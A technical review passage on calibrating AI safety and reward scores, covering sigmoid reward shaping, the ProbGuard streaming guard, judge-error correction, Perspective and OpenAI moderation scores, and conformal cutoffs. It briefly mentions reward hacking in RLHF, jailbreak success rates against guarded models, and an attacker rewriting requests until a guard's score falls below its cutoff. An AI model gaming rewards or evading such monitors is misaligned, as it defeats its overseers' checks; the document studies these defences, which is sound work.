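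The derivation requires P(good) to be a real win probability, so kappa should be the sharpness an analyst gets by fitting margins to comparisons. If a model's margins are four times too large, kappa should be 0.25. Two reward models may need different values because each has its own scale. Wang and colleagues' formula uses the Bradley-Terry scores without rescaling them, which is correct only if both reward models are already calibrated.

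Wang and colleagues trained language models to be helpful and harmless, and reported substantial improvements over training on untransformed rewards. These results support the transformation as a training method, but the experiments did not test whether the sigmoids matched observed win rates. A reward that gives little extra credit for very high scores could improve training even if the sigmoids did not match those rates.

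### Sigmoid reward shaping

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later compared several ways of transforming rewards. They concluded that the reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward, drops the logarithm and trains on sigmoid(r − r_ref), the estimated probability that a response beats a reference answer.

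They tested it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with two preference datasets, one of which, HH-RLHF, includes comparisons of harmlessness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of another model, its win rate was at least 5 percentage points above those of competing methods. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, so this result is not evidence about safety. The method also resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data and needed only one reference answer per prompt.

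The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid treat bad answers very differently. The table shows how much the reward rises per point of score.

| Centred score | Log-sigmoid, kappa = 1 | Sigmoid, kappa = 1 | Sigmoid, kappa = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.049 |

With the plain sigmoid at kappa = 1, an answer far below the reference gains almost nothing from a small improvement, which is a drawback if the worst answers are the harmful ones. At kappa = 0.25, the same answer gains nearly as much per point as one level with the reference. The sharpness therefore determines which answers training focuses on improving, even with only one reward and no cutoff.

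## Measured continuations as the target: ProbGuard

Most of the scorers described so far need a curve to turn their scores into probabilities, and someone has to fit or choose its sharpness. *ProbGuard*, a guard from August 2026, is trained on a measured frequency instead. Its developers stop a language model a few tokens into an answer, let it finish 16 times, and measure the share of results that are unsafe. The guard learns to predict this share from the beginning of the answer, so that an operator can stop a dangerous answer early. SEAT also acts while a model is writing, but its running risk depends on a sharpness set by hand.

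### From continuations to a target

The risk after k tokens is the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, given the prompt and the answer so far. The developers estimate it and train the guard as follows:

1. Stop the language model after k tokens, with k between 5 and 15.
2. Continue from that point 16 times, for up to 512 tokens, with a sampling temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's own token probabilities unchanged.
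3. Have a judge model label each finished answer 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.
4. Average the 16 labels to get the target, t.
5. Train the guard to output a probability p that minimises the log loss, with t in place of a yes-or-no label.

If 4 of the 16 answers are unsafe, t is 0.25, and the loss is lowest at p = 0.25. When the guard cannot distinguish between several openings, it gives them all the same p, and the loss is lowest when that p is the average of their targets. Training therefore pushes the guard towards calibrated probabilities, at least for prompts and models like those in the training data.

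The judge, CalibEval, is a small text classifier. According to Hugging Face's *CalibEval* page, it outputs a probability of harm, which the evaluation code converts to a label using a cutoff of 0.5 by default. At that cutoff, the judge's sharpness doesn't affect the labels. The cutoff also discards information. If 16 answers each have a probability of 0.4, the target is 0. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.4, which would be right only if the judge were calibrated.

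ProbGuard takes as input the prompt and the language model's next-token probabilities at each step, instead of the tokens the model chose. It keeps the 50 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Because different models divide text differently, it converts each token to text and splits that text into its own tokens. It represents every token by a list of numbers, and its input for the step is the average of these lists, weighted by the probabilities. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, the input reflects both, whereas the text would show only one. This works with any language model whose token probabilities are available, without access to the model's internal state.

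### How many continuations are enough?

If the true risk is C, the share of unsafe answers among N continuations has a standard error of sqrt(C × (1 − C)/N). At C = 0.5, that is 0.125 for 16 continuations and 0.044 for 128. Even 16 safe continuations in a row are compatible with a true risk of up to 17%.

The developers compared smaller samples with a reference of 128 continuations, starting from the first ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU for short). The third column gives the share of these openings that changed between safe and unsafe when the target was turned into a verdict. The last column gives the estimated error relative to the true risk.

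| Continuations | Typical difference from reference | Changed verdicts | Estimated true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 5.6% | 0.106 |
| 16 | 0.071 | 3.6% | 0.075 |
| 32 | 0.046 | 2.8% | 0.053 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.8% | 0.038 |
| 128 | 0 | 0% | 0.027 |

The estimate is needed because the smaller samples seem to be drawn from the same 128 continuations as the reference. If so, the squared difference from the reference should average C × (1 − C) × (1/N − 1/128). All four measured differences fit this formula if C × (1 − C) averages about 0.09, but they don't match what independent samples would give. The reference is also a sample, and its error is zero only because errors are measured against it.

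These results concern the targets, and the developers did not report how the number of continuations used in training affects the guard's performance. The effect may be small, because log loss is linear in the target t, so random errors in the targets average out over many openings. Training on one continuation from each of 16 openings could even work better than training on 16 continuations from one opening. Sampling error matters more in testing, because it adds to the measured error of even a perfect guard.

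### Calibration on three models

The developers trained the guard on 3,000 harmful prompts from three collections, PKU, WildGuard and SEval, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts from each. The table shows the results after ten tokens. It also gives the lowest value among 13 other methods for each measure, and the method with the lowest value is not always the same.

| Model and prompts | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best other | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best other |
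|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 0.0249 | 0.0979 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.0215 | 0.1172 | 0.0259 | 0.0999 |
| Qwen3-8B, SEval | 0.0563 | 0.2112 | 0.0539 | 0.1187 |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0881 | 0.0275 | 0.1075 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildGuard | 0.0328 | 0.0838 | 0.0466 | 0.1238 |
| Llama 3 8B, SEval | 0.0690 | 0.1338 | 0.0989 | 0.0942 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 0.0070 | 0.0088 |
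| Gemma 2 9B, WildGuard | 0.0117 | 0.0391 | 0.0130 | 0.0290 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SEval | 0.0272 | 0.0697 | 0.0347 | 0.0600 |

ProbGuard has the lowest Brier score in all nine settings, but ShieldHead, a classifier that reads the language model's internal state, has a slightly lower ECE for Llama 3 on SEval. The abstract's claim that ProbGuard has the best calibration in all nine settings therefore doesn't hold for ECE.

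These Brier scores are lower than ordinary ones because they compare each prediction with the average of several labels, not with a single outcome. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, sampling error should contribute about 0.09/16, or 0.0056. Subtracting this from 0.0141 leaves 0.0085, so the guard's predictions typically miss the true risk by about 0.09. Measured against a single continuation, the guard's Brier score would be about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the strongest baseline, which is still clearly better, but by a factor of two instead of eight.

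The errors for Gemma on PKU are probably small because its answers were nearly always safe. A method that assigned almost no risk to every opening would then do well without distinguishing riskier openings from safer ones.

### A comparison of different events

The strongest baseline for Qwen3-8B on PKU is Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores an answer token by token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also used sampled continuations to make the guard's training labels. It marked a token as the start of unsafe content only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a second judge, instructed not to predict what came next, found the text so far unsafe. The guard therefore learned to detect whether an answer is already unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) also estimates the probability that an answer is already unsafe, which rises only when the harmful part begins.

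After ten harmless words, 12 of 16 continuations might still turn out unsafe. The correct forecast is 0.75, while the correct probability that the text is already unsafe is close to 0. A perfect detector of unsafe text would therefore have a squared error of 0.56 as a forecaster on this example. Other baselines, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, were built to classify complete texts. Their high error on ten-token openings shows that an operator should not read their scores as forecasts, but it doesn't show that the scores are poorly calibrated for classifying complete texts.

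A fairer test would fit a Platt curve from each baseline's scores to the new targets before comparing them. ProbGuard reports no such step, and it could change the results a lot. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, has an ECE of 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.59 for Qwen3-8B on PKU. An average gap of 0.62 accounts for at least 0.62², or 0.39, of that Brier score, so correcting the average in each bin would remove about two thirds of it.

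One of the developers' experiments helps separate the effect of the target from that of the input. They trained a version of the guard on the same targets but gave it the chosen tokens instead of the probabilities. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, this version had a slightly higher Brier score than the one given probabilities (0.0159 versus 0.0141) but a lower ECE (0.0179 versus 0.0249). Nearly all of the improvement over Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore came without the probabilities. The probabilities helped more for Llama 3, lowering the Brier score from 0.0286 to 0.0227 and the ECE from 0.041 to 0.028.

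The comparison omits the most relevant competitor, StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues presented in *Predict, Don't React* (April 2026). StreamGuard also learns from 16 continuations with log loss. They drew four continuations from each of four language models and averaged a judge's scores. They tested the guard's decisions, not its calibration, but their experiments show how the definition of risk affects the guard. "In time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence.

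| Target | Unsafe answers flagged in time | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average, four models | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Highest score, four models | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score, four models | 82.5% | 4.1% |
| Average, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 5.2% |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 4.4% |

The highest score doesn't estimate the probability of harm, because if each of 16 continuations has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 81%. The last two rows show that the results also depend on which model writes the continuations. An average over four models may be a useful general warning, but it isn't calibrated for any one of them. ProbGuard's targets also aren't calibrated for an operator who uses a different sampling temperature or allows much longer answers.

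### Stopping attacks after ten tokens

Another test used the guard to stop Qwen3-8B's answers to six kinds of attack, using 100 harmful prompts each from AdvBench and HarmBench. Without a defence, about 46% of attacks succeeded. With the guard reading only the first ten steps, at most 1% succeeded for every kind of attack on either prompt set. Llama Guard 3, the best baseline on average, let through 2.4%. GPT-5 judged the answers, so the evaluation didn't rely on the judge that supplied the training labels.

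However, all of these prompts were harmful, so a guard that stopped every answer would have achieved 0%. The developers chose each method's cutoff for the best F1 on separate PKU data, but they don't report what share of ordinary requests the guard would stop. Kavumba and colleagues' test included harmless answers, which provide the kind of check missing here. An operator would also need to know whether predicted risks are accurate for harmless prompts, where a small overestimate could affect most of the traffic.

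### When the judge is wrong

The same judge, CalibEval, supplied the labels for both training and evaluation. If it consistently misjudges some kind of answer, the guard can learn the same mistake and still have a low ECE.

Two error rates determine the average effect. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags. If a share C of the answers is unsafe, then

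share flagged = TPR × C + FPR × (1 − C).

On 1,000 PKU answers with existing labels, CalibEval had a TPR of 0.944 and an FPR of 0.058. GPT-5 had a TPR of 0.996 and an FPR of 0.414. The next table shows what each judge would report on average.

| True share unsafe | Flagged by CalibEval | Flagged by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.414 |
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.420 |
| 0.10 | 0.147 | 0.472 |
| 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.705 |
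| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.996 |

CalibEval's errors pull the targets towards the middle. False positives matter most when harm is rare. At a true risk of 1%, about 86% of the answers CalibEval flags are safe. GPT-5's false positive rate may be high partly because it judges harm more strictly than the people who labelled PKU.

Solving the equation for C gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

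C = (share flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Suppose CalibEval flags 400 of 1,600 continuations, or 25%. The corrected unsafe share is (0.25 − 0.058)/0.886, or about 0.217, which is about 347 continuations. These would produce about 328 correct flags, and the other 1,253 would produce about 73 false ones, for a total of about 400.

An analyst should apply this correction to the trained guard's outputs, not to individual targets. A target of 0 out of 16 would become −0.065, and log loss has no minimum when the target is negative. An output of 0.147, which is an average over many similar openings, becomes 0.10. Changing the sharpness and offset cannot make the same correction, because the correction is linear in the probability, not in the log-odds.

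The correction also makes estimates less precise. Dividing by TPR − FPR increases the sampling error by 13% for CalibEval and by 72% for GPT-5. The error rates are uncertain too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals. CalibEval's FPR comes from about 500 safe answers, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.08. If the judge flags 7% of answers, the corrected risk is 1.4%, but FPRs within this interval give corrected risks from below zero to 3.5%. Only more human labels, not more continuations, can narrow that range.

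Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of positive cases changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same, but these rates often change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured TPR − FPR for a judge of answers to biology questions and found 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on another model's answers can reverse which model seems better.

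The early-stopping results also show that a judge's error rates can differ between sets of answers. GPT-5 judged 0.75% of the attacks on the defended model successful. Correcting this with its error rates on PKU gives (0.0075 − 0.414)/0.582, or −0.70, which is impossible for a success rate. GPT-5 must make far fewer false positives on these answers, probably because refusals and interrupted answers are easier to recognise as safe than PKU's safe answers. CalibEval's error rates also come from PKU's own answers, so they may not apply to the continuations that the three language models wrote.

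The correction cannot fix the risk estimate for a single prompt either. The 16 continuations share a prompt and an opening, so a judge that misclassifies one may misclassify them all. If it labels every explanation of how to kill a Linux process as violent, the target is 1 instead of 0. A judge that misses a whole type of harm gives a target of 0, however many continuations it reads. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that when a judge flags nothing, only independent data such as human labels can bound the true rate.

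### Process reward models

Park and colleagues retrained process reward models on measured success rates. Their target was the share of eight continuations that reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Checking a final answer against a known one is easier than judging harm and leaves less room for error.

They trained on 500 problems from MATH and tested on similar problems (MATH500) and on harder competition problems (AIME). The table gives some of the results.

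| Problems and language model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.241 | 0.069 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| AIME, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

The third row is weak evidence. Llama 3.2 1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems in one attempt, so always predicting failure would be almost as accurate. The last row is better evidence, since R1-Qwen-7B solved 14%.

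Park and colleagues also compared retraining with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin), all fitted to the original scores. This comparison is missing for ProbGuard. The corrections often helped with weak models but typically failed on AIME. Retraining worked better because the scorer could use the type of problem and the stage of the solution.

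They then used the probabilities to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 7 at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. With the original, overconfident scores, Llama 3.2 1B made about one attempt per MATH500 problem and solved 23%. With calibrated scores, it used 64% of the 64-attempt maximum and solved 46%, close to the 48% it reached with all 64. The original scores led to too few attempts, although they were good enough for ranking solutions.

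Park and colleagues based the number of attempts on their cautious estimate, the 10th percentile of the success rate. A safety guard could similarly predict the 90th percentile of the risk, whereas ProbGuard predicts only the average. But a guard trained on percentiles would need more continuations per opening than one trained on averages, because sampling error does not average out of a percentile. For example, if every partial solution had a true success rate of 0.5, the 10th percentile of the rates measured from eight continuations each would be 0.25, entirely because of the small sample.

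## Public moderation scores: Perspective and the OpenAI Moderation endpoint

ProbGuard's developers chose the event their probabilities refer to and measured how often it happened. Developers who use a public moderation service receive scores between 0 and 1 for each text, with only the provider's documents to explain them. Two widely used services are Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and OpenAI's Moderation endpoint. Both give higher scores to texts that their models rate as more likely to be toxic or to violate a policy. Outsiders have treated both services' scores as probabilities, but the scores refer to different events.

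### The share of readers who object

Perspective has scored online comments since 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Its main score is for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Jigsaw's explanation of the score has changed over time. Its early project page, Conversation AI, described a score based on a text's similarity to comments that people had called toxic. In later documentation, which ModsysML reproduces, the score is based on votes by three to ten raters per training comment, and each comment's label is the share of raters who tagged it as toxic. A model that learned these labels perfectly would predict the share of readers who find a comment toxic. According to the documentation, a score of 0.9 means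 that nine out of ten people would find the comment toxic.

The share of readers who would call a comment toxic does not measure how severe the comment is. If nearly every reader calls a crude insult toxic but only half recognise a veiled threat, the insult scores close to 1 and the threat 0.5, although the threat is worse. Perspective has a separate score for severe toxicity, but if its labels are also shares of raters, a score of 0.3 means that three in ten readers would call the comment severely toxic.

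A toxicity score of 0.5 can mean that readers are evenly split, or that the model can't tell whether all of them would object or none would. The documentation uses both readings, since it also describes scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as cases where the model is uncertain. A human reviewer can settle the second kind of case, but in the first kind another reviewer might well disagree.

To test the share reading, an analyst needs several votes per comment and must keep the share that are "toxic". If 200 comments score 0.8 and five readers judge each one, about 800 of the 1,000 votes should be "toxic". If the analyst used majority labels instead, an accurate score would look much too low, because a majority of the five readers would vote "toxic" on 94% of the comments.

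Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject the share reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* and call the scores uncalibrated. They cite a 2017 note in which Jigsaw said it normalised the scores on a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. If a score is the probability of toxicity in such a set, it needs the base-rate correction, which turns 0.9 into 0.5 where 10% of comments are toxic. Jigsaw has retrained its models since 2017, so the note may not describe the current scores. Hartmann and colleagues also rely on documents and earlier studies, and did not compare scores with votes themselves.

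Some of their other evidence is stronger. The public definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect, but the rating instructions let raters tag a comment for either one, so the labels cover more comments than the definition does. They also cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Read as a probability, the Hindi score means that only one in ten Hindi speakers would object to the word, which is hard to believe.

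### Advised cutoffs and the end of the service

The documentation that ModsysML reproduces suggests different scores for different purposes.

| Purpose | Suggested scores |
|---|---|
| Small team of moderators, holding comments for review | 0.9 and above |
| Large team reviewing everything, choosing where to spend extra time | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Social science research on harassment | cutoff of 0.7 or 0.9 |
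| Removing toxic text from machine-learning data | cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95 |

The cutoffs for data filtering are the highest because lower ones make bias more likely. The documentation also advises against fully automated moderation. Some influential research used a cutoff of 0.5, which is lower than any in the table.

No choice of cutoff can correct a score that measures the wrong event. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any cutoff was 0.33, and refitting the sharpness and offset would not have raised it.

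According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and then close, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

### From confidence to probability at OpenAI

OpenAI's endpoint checks text and images against OpenAI's own policies, whereas Perspective predicts how people will perceive a comment. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* makes a similar distinction between Perspective and traditional tools for enforcing specific policies. A policy may allow swearing that most readers find offensive but prohibit a polite, inoffensive request for help with a crime. The endpoint covers 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and illicit activity, and returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each. Developers can also build their own rules on the scores.

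In one of its two descriptions of these scores, OpenAI calls each score the model's "confidence" that the input violates the policy. This description appears in a version of its guide that already covers the omni-moderation models. From this wording, readers can tell that the scores are ordered, but not how often texts with a given score violate the policy. OpenAI also warns in the guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so custom rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

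OpenAI's 2024 announcement of omni-moderation, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, makes the stronger claim that the scores "now more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation and will be significantly more consistent across future models. In a forum version of the announcement, OpenAI adds that cutoffs set with one model should work very similarly with later ones. The word "now" implies that the older model's scores matched this probability less well. The guide's warning still applies, because OpenAI was only predicting consistency for models it had not yet released.

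The number of texts flagged at a fixed cutoff can change when a model is updated, even if both versions are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts break the rules. The older model gives 200 texts a score of 0.5, and half of them are violations. It gives the rest a score of 0. The newer model gives 100 texts a score of 0.9, including 90 violations, and the other 900 a score of about 0.011, including the remaining 10 violations. Both models are calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.6 flags no texts with the older model and 100 with the newer one. The cutoff represents the same level of risk for both models, but the workload and error rates change.

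The announcement also reports large gains in many languages, such as a 6.4-fold improvement for Telugu. These gains are in the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking, so they don't support the claim about calibration.

OpenAI's guide for developers lists the endpoint as free under the model name "omni-moderation-latest". In their 2026 paper, Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind this name may change. However, OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. As long as OpenAI keeps that version available, a developer could use it to keep scores stable while testing its successor.

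### Probabilities that nobody seems to have checked

A search found no independent calibration tests of either service from 2025 or 2026, although some may exist. Tests of other moderation models show why the provider's own claims are not enough. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares eight other models on WildGuardMix and finds ECEs from 0.034 for Jev to 0.189 for Span-01. Better ranking does not guarantee better calibration. Supervised training of the model Kev raised the chance that it ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one from 0.835 to 0.934, but its ECE fell only from 0.121 to 0.119.

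Outsiders often skip this check. The comment platform Coral, in its *CommentRevisionPerspectiveMetadata*, calls the Perspective score the "percentage chance" that people would consider a comment toxic. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes OpenAI's scores as calibrated probabilities.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) calls both services' scores "output probabilities" and computes a safety score as 1 minus the highest of them. The paper evaluates how well such scores rank texts. Calibration can change that ranking, because taking the highest score means comparing categories, and each category may need its own sharpness. Suppose one text scores 0.65 for harassment and another scores 0.70 for violence, with low scores elsewhere. If the violence scores are overconfident and need a sharpness of 0.5, the 0.70 becomes 0.60, and the first text now ranks as less safe than the second.

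The same paper recorded Llama Guard's verdicts only as labels and assigned safety scores of 0.9 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.05 to a specific type of violation. These scores lie between 0 and 1, but the researchers chose them rather than estimating them from outcomes.

### Old outputs, new scores

A provider can also change its scores without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this had affected published results. They rescored texts that earlier researchers had scored with Perspective and compared the new scores with the old ones.

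Their first test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. The original scores date from before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues collected new ones in February 2023.

| Score of the whole sentence | Original number | Number in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
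| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts with a score above 0.5 fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, though the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

These figures probably overstate the change for ordinary text. High scores are rare on most of the web, so a collection built to fill the top score ranges also gathers many harmless sentences that the old version scored too high. Any later version with different errors would score those sentences lower. In the preprint, Pozzobon and colleagues list a sentence about an Indonesian football club, Semen Padang, which fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and one that begins by defining arthropods, which fell from 0.84 to 0.11. A sentence with an obscene insult rose from 0.11 to 0.89. Because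 the football sentence scored above the insult in the old version and below it in the new one, no sharpness or offset could convert the old scores into the new ones, and researchers had to score the texts again.

The second test concerned HELM, a benchmark that ranked 37 language models on several measures, including the share of their outputs that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM scored each model when it was added and kept those scores, so the ranking could mix versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

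Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. UDDIA, a method then only a few months old, had a published result of 33.2% for the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Rescoring the same outputs gave 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method's fresh score with the published 33.2% could therefore have reported an improvement that came entirely from Perspective's update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the change, and Jigsaw had said it could not notify users of every update.

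### When the provider changes the curve

Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore all earlier models too. An operator can use the same method to detect silent updates, but needs human labels to decide what to do about them.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled comments, 100 of them harmful, and uses a cutoff of 0.8.

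| Version and cutoff | Harmful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.8 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| New version, 0.8 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| New version, 0.6 | 84 | 40 | 124 |

Without labels, the operator would see only that the number of flags had halved, which might look like a welcome drop in false alarms. The labels show that the old cutoff now misses half of the harmful comments, and that 0.6 gives slightly better results than before. The operator should therefore take these steps:

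1. Keep a sample of texts with human labels based on the operator's own rules, along with every score, the date and the model name.
2. Score the sample again at regular intervals and before any planned switch.
3. If the scores have changed, choose a new cutoff from the labels. If the system uses the scores as probabilities, refit the curve as well and check it on labelled texts that the fit did not use.
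4. Add recent texts regularly, including some that the current version scores as harmless.

The last step avoids the selection problem in RealToxicityPrompts. A sample of only flagged texts contains the old version's false alarms but none of its misses, so it would make almost any replacement look better than it is. Sample size also matters because ECE tends to be too high in small samples, which is partly why Hu pooled the items from seven benchmarks.

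Perspective's users have until the end of December to score their labelled samples one last time. They can then compare those scores with a replacement's to find the comments that the two score differently. For research, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. They published record identifiers instead of the texts, so some texts may become impossible to recover.

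*Perspective API alternative*, from the competitor Moderation API, advertises migration in under an hour. That may be enough time to change the code, but a cutoff chosen for Perspective does not carry over to another service just because both return scores between 0 and 1. A Perspective score of 0.8 is meant to predict that eight in ten readers would find a comment toxic, while a score of 0.8 from OpenAI is meant to be an 80% probability that a text violates one of OpenAI's policies.

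## Choosing a cutoff from observed errors instead of a sharpness

An operator who only needs to flag or allow each text doesn't need probabilities. They can score a labelled sample and set the cutoff where the errors in that sample are acceptable. This works with any score that ranks texts, whatever its scale. In this section, a higher score means a more harmful text.

### The conformal rule

Suppose an operator wants to flag at most 1% of harmless answers and has 1,000 answers that reviewers judged harmless. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn ranks into limits on error rates, gives this rule:

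1. Score the 1,000 calibration answers and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Use the 991st score as the cutoff.
3. Flag any new answer with a higher score.

Nine calibration answers lie above the cutoff, so the rule flags a new harmless answer only if it ranks in the top ten of all 1,001. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%. Using the 990th score as the cutoff would raise that chance to 11/1,001, just over 1%. With n harmless answers and a false-alarm limit of alpha, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − alpha), rounded up. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 harmless answers.

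The sharpness has no effect on these decisions. Suppose the 991st raw score is 3.0 and a new answer scores 3.4.

| | kappa = 0.5 | kappa = 1 | kappa = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff after the sigmoid | 0.818 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| New answer after the sigmoid | 0.846 | 0.968 | 0.999 |

The new answer is above the cutoff in every column. Any strictly increasing transformation preserves the order of the scores, so the same calibration answer stays in 991st place and the same new answers rank above it. Isotonic regression is an exception because it can merge neighbouring scores into ties.

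Kappa still matters if a system combines several sigmoids before applying the cutoff. A conformal cutoff could replace SEAT's hand-set 0.75 and would keep false positives within the limit at any kappa. But kappa would affect how answers rank, and therefore how many attacks SEAT stops.

### What the guarantee covers

The 1% limit applies to the average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 1,000 answers and no ties, the actual false positive rate for a particular sample usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%, and it exceeds 1% about 46% of the time. A more cautious operator could use the 995th score as the cutoff, which reduces the chance of exceeding 1% to about 7%.

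The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the false positive rate when this fails. If the distribution of harmless items shifts by a total variation distance of epsilon (the largest change in the probability of any event), the rate is at most alpha + epsilon. A shift of 0.05 could therefore raise a 1% limit to 6%.

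Attackers who disguise harmful requests increase the number of misses, which this rule doesn't limit. They don't affect the false positive rate, because their requests are not harmless. To limit misses to 1%, an operator would calibrate on 1,000 harmful answers and flag every answer that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of those. That limit depends on new harmful answers resembling the calibration answers, so an attacker can break it by rewriting a request until the answer scores below the cutoff.

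Conformal risk control, which *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes as an extension of conformal prediction, can limit the average of a bounded loss. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, states that the loss must change in only one direction as the cutoff moves. For losses between 0 and 1, the operator adds 1 to the total loss on n calibration items, divides by n + 1, and chooses a cutoff that keeps the result at or below the limit, alpha.

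*CORA* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that operates a mobile phone. The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled actions and a 1% limit, the cutoff may let through at most nine harmful ones. *CORA* interprets the limit to mean that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the average loss also includes blocked actions. If the agent carries out only a tenth of the actions it proposes, up to 10% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

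### Ties among scores

Bista and colleagues tested the conformal rule on emails, with a 1% limit on flagging legitimate ones. They calibrated it on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested it on 7,991 emails, about half of them phishing or spam. For comparison, they chose an ordinary cutoff on a separate validation set.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Legitimate flagged, ordinary | Harmful caught, ordinary | Legitimate flagged, conformal | Harmful caught, conformal |
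|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the ordinary cutoff for all three scorers, as expected from an increasing transformation.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the 4% for Claude, because a cutoff that flagged at most 17 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set would rarely flag 4% of similar emails later. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so the ordinary cutoff probably fell on a score that many emails shared, and the rule flagged all of them. If so, much of the conformal rule's advantage in this test came from treating ties more strictly.

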